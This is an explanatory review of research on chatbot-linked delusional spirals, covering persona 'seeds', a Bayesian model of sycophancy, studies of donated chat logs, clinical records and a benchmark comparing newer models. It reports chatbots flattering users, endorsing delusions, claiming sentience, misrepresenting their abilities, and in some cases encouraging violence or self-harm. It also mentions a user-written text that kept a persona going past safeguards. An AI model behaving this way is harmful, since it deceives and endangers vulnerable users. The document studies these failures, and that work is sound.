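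It is unclear how much information a seed transmits. One commenter compared it to a prion, a misfolded protein that causes others to misfold. A prion passes on little information because the other proteins could already take that shape, and a model may likewise need only slight prompting. Another commenter tested this informally by giving Qwen3 and o3 the output of a program that strings together New Age phrases, and both replied with more mysticism. Passages from two esoteric books, scrambled almost word by word, had no such effect on any model tried. These results suggest that a chatbot needs only reasonably coherent mystical text to turn mystical, even if the text was not specially designed as a seed.

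Lopez takes seriously the possibility that personas have goals and recruit people to serve them. Several commenters thought this idea unnecessary, and one compared the personas to chain letters. Texts that get people to copy them become common, whether or not anything intends it.

The vast majority of the cases began with GPT-4o, which is unsurprising because the model was answering about 65% of ChatGPT queries, according to a figure Lopez cites. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. Lopez therefore suspects an update on 27 March more than the late April update that made the model more flattering. Many users attributed the rise to a change on 10 April that let ChatGPT draw on past chats, but the rise had already begun. All these dates come from what people chose to post, so a fashion for posting about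 personas could also produce a sudden rise.

The word "parasitic" drew the sharpest objections. Lopez had written that most cases were "clearly parasitic", mainly because the personas reinforced their users' false beliefs. A commenter called this deeply unsupported and asked for data. Lopez replied that it was a personal assessment, conceded it may have been overstated, and softened the wording. Another commenter pointed out that the post examined the personas' writings closely but hardly discussed what the users believed. Someone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble might well post strange texts on its behalf out of misguided altruism, and calling the persona a parasite doesn't help to explain that.

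The sample is also limited to people who posted, and Lopez had few transcripts of the conversations behind the posts. Only one was a good example of a persona inducing "psychosis", by which Lopez meant strong delusions, not a clinical diagnosis. Without the transcripts, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot or the user introduced an idea. Lopez guessed, with little confidence, that there were 2,000 to 10,000 cases in all. That is at most one in 80,000 of the roughly 800 million ChatGPT users Lopez mentions, and many of those cases would involve no delusion.

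Lopez's cases complicate the idea of private mythologies. People with different interests ended up with the same themes of spirals and recursion, and some were upset to find that insights they had reached with their chatbot had appeared elsewhere. N's fixation on recursion looks similar, and A and N both used images of mirrors. But Drake had given A and N a transcript about recursion, while some of Lopez's users had started from seeds written by others. Models trained on similar text may also favor the same images. The cases could therefore have arisen in different ways despite their shared vocabulary.

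One commenter under Lopez's post described a similar experience that lasted from April to about late June 2025. The commenter had set out to study personas, passed chat transcripts from model to model, and then had the AI condense itself into a short text for starting new chats. Around that time, the commenter began to feel directly connected to the AI, and then wrote blog posts about a physics theory that the commenter now calls basically impossible. The commenter later agreed that the symptoms were close to mania.

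The commenter's explanation was that a chatbot amplifies tendencies some people already have and feeds them back, "just like an amplifier next to a microphone". This is the same metaphor as howlround, although the commenter did not use the word. The method also resembles Drake's, but in this case the person changed. The account is not enough to establish that the transcripts were responsible, because the commenter was also short of sleep at the time and was looking back on a period of disturbed judgment.

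### Howlround as a word for flattery

Watters also got the word from a commenter, who had suggested "howlround" for chatbots' tendency to "glaze" their users. This meaning is broader than the moderators' because it covers anyone whose opinions a chatbot repeats back with praise, whether or not they are deluded. Watters attributes the other meaning, a fault inside the model, to "some researchers". The plural makes the idea sound more established than Drake's single-author preprint does.

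She writes mainly about the word "feedback", which she traces to a 1916 patent by the engineer Edwin Colpitts. People now use it for everything from teaching to politics, and she argues that doing so means adopting an engineer's way of seeing. The same caution applies to howlround, because a person, unlike a microphone, can doubt a reply, close the window or ask a friend. The commenter who had used the amplifier image said they got out of the state by using the phrase "The moon is cheese" as a reminder that the chatbot would agree with anything.

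## What chat logs and formal models show about users and chatbots

In what psychiatrists call a *folie à deux*, two people share a delusion and each strengthens it in the other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose in *Technological folie à deux* that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot, though they do not claim that the chatbot believes anything. Two of them work in UK mental health clinics and have seen this pattern in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

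The "bidirectional belief amplification" hypothesis attributes the loop to tendencies in both users and chatbots. People give extra weight to information that fits their beliefs, and chatbots are sycophantic and adapt to the conversation. If a user suspects that colleagues are plotting, the chatbot may treat the suspicion as plausible, and the user may take its fluent, confident reply as an outside opinion. The risk is probably greater for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and for isolated people, who have fewer others to check with.

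Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o mini. One copy played an employee with varying degrees of paranoia whose team had gone to lunch without them. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Paranoia in either party's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message, with coefficients of 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot. This is weak evidence about people, because the simulated user was also a language model following its context, and some of the chatbots were instructed to reinforce paranoia. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

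### Rational users and selected facts

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, left human biases out altogether. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. The user is trying to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

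1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each points toward the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4.
3. The bot reports one fact, true or invented.
4. The user revises the odds that the false answer is right:

new odds = old odds × P(report | false answer) / P(report | true answer)

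At first, the user assumes that the bot picks its facts impartially, so a misleading report multiplies the user's odds for the false answer by 1.5 (0.6/0.4) and a correct one divides them by 1.5. The researchers called a spiral "catastrophic" if the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds, which takes twelve more misleading reports than correct ones.

An impartial bot reports one of its two facts at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing a fact if necessary. A factual sycophant does the same but never invents facts. A control bot makes random claims regardless of the user's opinion. The researchers varied how often each of the last three bots behaved this way instead of impartially, and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting.

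True facts can mislead when a chatbot selects them to please the user. Suppose vaccines are safe but the user says they seem dangerous. A factual sycophant has two facts to choose from, each with a 60% chance of suggesting that vaccines are safe. Both do so 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and in the other 64% the bot reports an alarming fact. An impartial bot would report one only 40% of the time. Because the user assumes the bot is impartial, they give the report too much weight. Their belief that vaccines are dangerous rises from 50% to 60% after one alarming report, 69% after two and 77% after three.

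As the belief grows, the user voices the fear more often and the bot reports more alarming facts. When the user says instead that vaccines are safe, the same bot reports an alarming fact only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). While the belief is below about 71%, reassuring reports remain more common and tend to move the user back toward the truth. Above that level, alarming reports are more common and tend to move the user further from it. This tipping point is roughly comparable to the loop gain of 1 at which an echo becomes a howl. Chandra and colleagues do not give it, but it follows from their settings if the bot is always sycophantic.

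In the simulations, users who assumed the bot was impartial almost never spiraled when it was. When the bot was always sycophantic and could invent facts, half of them did. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate significantly. Random claims also caused spirals, but fewer than sycophancy did at every level, so agreement caused more harm than false information alone. Restricting the sycophantic bot to true facts lowered the rate but didn't eliminate the effect.

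The researchers then gave the user full knowledge of the bot's strategy except for how often the bot used it, so the user had to estimate the level of sycophancy along with the answer to the question. Spirals became much rarer. With a bot that could invent facts, they were still significantly more common than in the impartial baseline when sycophancy was between 10% and 50%, but above that range the user could easily detect the flattery. The factual sycophant was harder to detect, and it significantly increased spirals when sycophancy was 20% or higher.

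The informed user's average risk over all levels of sycophancy has a mathematical limit. If people start at 50% and correctly understand how their evidence reaches them, at most about one in 99 can ever become 99% sure of something false. The high spiral rates therefore come from a user who reasons perfectly but is wrong about the bot. That seems to describe many real users, though not all. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two men whose delusions made the news, who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

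Under the model's assumptions, sycophancy is enough to cause spirals even if the user is rational and well. The model cannot be used to estimate how often this happens to people, because the starting belief, the strength of the facts and the 99% threshold were chosen arbitrarily, and the user hears only from the bot. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but a less than ideal person might do better by ignoring the chatbot or asking a doctor.

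### Nineteen people's chats

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied what real users and chatbots wrote. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they invited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to donate their chats. Other participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, or were referred by journalists. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, were not in English or were hard to process. That left 19 people and 391,562 messages, 31% of them from one person's chats. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

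The team read the logs and developed 28 labels for things users and chatbots did. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well each label fit, and high scores counted as matches. To check these scores, the researchers rated 560 messages themselves, and the model's labels matched the majority's judgment on 78%. Agreement varied greatly by label. The table shows the average rate per participant for the most common chatbot labels, and how many of the model's matches in the sample were confirmed by a majority of the researchers.

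| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Brought in metaphysical themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarized the user's own words | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
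| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The figure for grand significance is the least reliable of the prominent ones. If only 4 in 13 matches were correct across all the messages, the true rate would be closer to 12% than 37.5%. But 13 messages are too few to correct the figure with confidence, and the human raters often disagreed about this label. The figure for claims of sentience is more reliable.

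Some of the paper's statements also conflict with its own data. Moore and colleagues call summaries the most common form of sycophancy, but their table shows that affirmation is far more common. They report sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged violence in 17% of cases according to one passage and 33% according to a figure. Users expressed such thoughts in only 82 messages, and only two participants did so five times or more, so either percentage reflects very few people. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Suicidal thoughts appeared in 69 messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

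Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot sent a message expressing romantic interest. The researchers suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people who have fallen in love with a chatbot may talk to it longer anyway.

Some users supplied the material themselves, much as Drake did. One asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, and pasted it into many new chats. Another gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence. A third, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and developed romantic feelings for it.

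The study has no comparison group. GPT-4o may have praised people just as often when helping them plan a holiday, so the rates describe these 19 cases but don't show what made them go wrong. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using their labels to separate delusional chats from ordinary ones.

### Four pathways of influence

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to work out who was influencing whom. They used nearly the same material (19 people and 390,447 messages), so their study is a reanalysis of the same cases, not independent evidence. They classified each message as either endorsing a delusion or not. About 15% of users' messages and 29% of chatbots' messages endorsed one.

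They then estimated influence along four pathways: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. In their model, each delusional message gives later messages a push that fades over time. Pushes that arrive before earlier ones have faded add up:

zₜ = e^(−λ)(zₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

Here z is the accumulated push along one pathway, u counts the new delusional messages, and λ sets how fast the push fades. The chance that a message is delusional depends on the writer's baseline and two accumulated pushes, one from the other party and one from the writer's own past:

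log-odds = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Each β is the strength of a pathway. The researchers chose the values of β and λ that best fit the sequence of labels in the logs. In the table, a half-life is the number of turns the influenced party takes before a push loses half its strength. The two middle columns are calculated from the published estimates, and the last column converts the average accumulated push into odds.

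| Pathway | Half-life in turns | Effect of one delusional message on the odds, next turn | Same effect, fifth turn | Average accumulated effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.0 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.0 | × 1.5 |
| User to self | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.3 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to self | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.4 | × 3.0 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but that effect was almost gone two turns later. The chatbot's effect on users started weaker and faded more slowly. The chatbot's effect on its own later replies was the largest in total. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it. The model fit the data significantly worse without the chatbot's influence on the user, which is evidence that the two influence each other rather than the chatbot merely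 echoing its user.

The flywheel is large in good part because chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as users did, which gave their self-influence more chances to accumulate. Per message, self-influence was similar in strength and duration for chatbots and users.

The self-influence that the model measures may not be causal, because the model gives each participant a baseline but not each conversation. Suppose someone discusses recipes in one chat and a sentient AI in another. Delusional messages will cluster in the second chat, and the model will tend to attribute the clustering to earlier messages influencing later ones, even if the topic explains all of it. A persona prompt or a stored memory could have the same effect. The researchers say that their method, which tests whether earlier messages help to predict later ones, cannot rule out hidden causes of this kind. They considered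 it unethical to run an experiment that provoked delusions in people. The labels are also imperfect, since human raters rejected about a quarter of the chatbot messages and a third of the user messages that the labeling model had labeled delusional.

Even so, this is the closest measured counterpart to Drake's idea. A chatbot's earlier statements predicted its later ones over longer stretches than the user's messages did. But the estimate concerns text in a conversation, not weights inside a model, and the effect of a single message fades within several turns, so it does not support the idea of a state that the model cannot escape.

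### New delusions and existing ones

Medical records can sometimes show whether a user was ill before the conversations began, which chat logs rarely do. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) reviewed patient records at Vanderbilt to estimate how common AI psychosis was and what part chatbots had played. This appears to be the study behind the 28 cases that *Psychiatric News* reported, or about 13 per 100,000 mental health patients.

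In most of those cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms. This is the best available evidence that chatbots worsen illness more often than they start it, but it is inconclusive. A chatbot did not necessarily make the other patients ill, since an illness can begin during heavy chatbot use for other reasons. *Psychiatric News* also reported that AI psychosis was more common among patients in their first episode, which could mean that chatbots help to bring on first episodes, or that those patients are younger and use chatbots more. The true number of cases is probably higher than recorded, because records include only what patients mentioned and clinicians wrote down.

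Bergson and colleagues mention only one earlier study of this kind, from Denmark. It is probably the one Moore and colleagues cite as finding 38 patients whose psychiatric notes suggested that a chatbot may have done harm. Neuroscience News' *Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania* seems to describe the same study, a search through the records of more than 54,000 patients. The article also emphasizes worsening delusions and mania in people with severe mental illness.

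Individual cases show how hard it is to separate the causes of a psychosis. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. The doctors attributed the episode to substance use. But the chatbot had appeared to back up his delusions and had contradicted medical advice, which can make a psychosis harder to treat even when the chatbot didn't cause it.

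### Newer models in the same conversations

Researchers can test the chatbot's half of the loop without putting anyone at risk by scripting the user's messages. In late 2025, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day in which a fictional user went from odd experiences to psychotic ideas. The user was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and asked increasingly suspicious questions about technology. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the last message. The test can show how a model handles a growing delusion, but because the script stayed the same whatever the models replied, it can't show whether their replies would make a delusion grow.

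In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) instead used real, donated conversations from 18 people. They took 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages. The model being tested received each excerpt up to one of the user's messages, including the original chatbot's replies, and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether that reply showed the behavior in question. The table gives the percentage of replies that did, for selected models.

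| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Ascribed grand significance | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 45.1 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 13.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 66.2 | 37.4 |

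The first row is a misleading baseline because the researchers picked these stretches for the behavior they contained. GPT-4o did much better when it answered the same messages again. Part of that gap may also come from memory, hidden instructions or a different version of the model in the original chats. Compared with the second row, GPT-5.4 does much better and Claude Opus 4.7 improves by less. Gemini 3.1 Pro is only slightly better at avoiding delusions, and Grok 4.20 is worse. All these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and the companies have since released newer ones.

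GPT-5.4's result is also relevant to the flywheel. Its context was full of replies that endorsed the user's delusion, but its own replies almost never did. A chatbot's earlier text can evidently influence its later text without determining it, and how strongly depends on the model. However, another model had written those earlier replies, and a model's own earlier replies might influence it more.

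When the researchers put 350 earlier messages in front of the stretch, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only longer conversations had that many earlier messages, so the two figures come from slightly different sets of chats. In a separate analysis, the researchers adjusted for how often delusional behavior had already appeared in the chatbot's earlier replies. An extra 100 messages still raised the rate of that behavior by about 4 percentage points, which suggests that the model was not just copying those replies.
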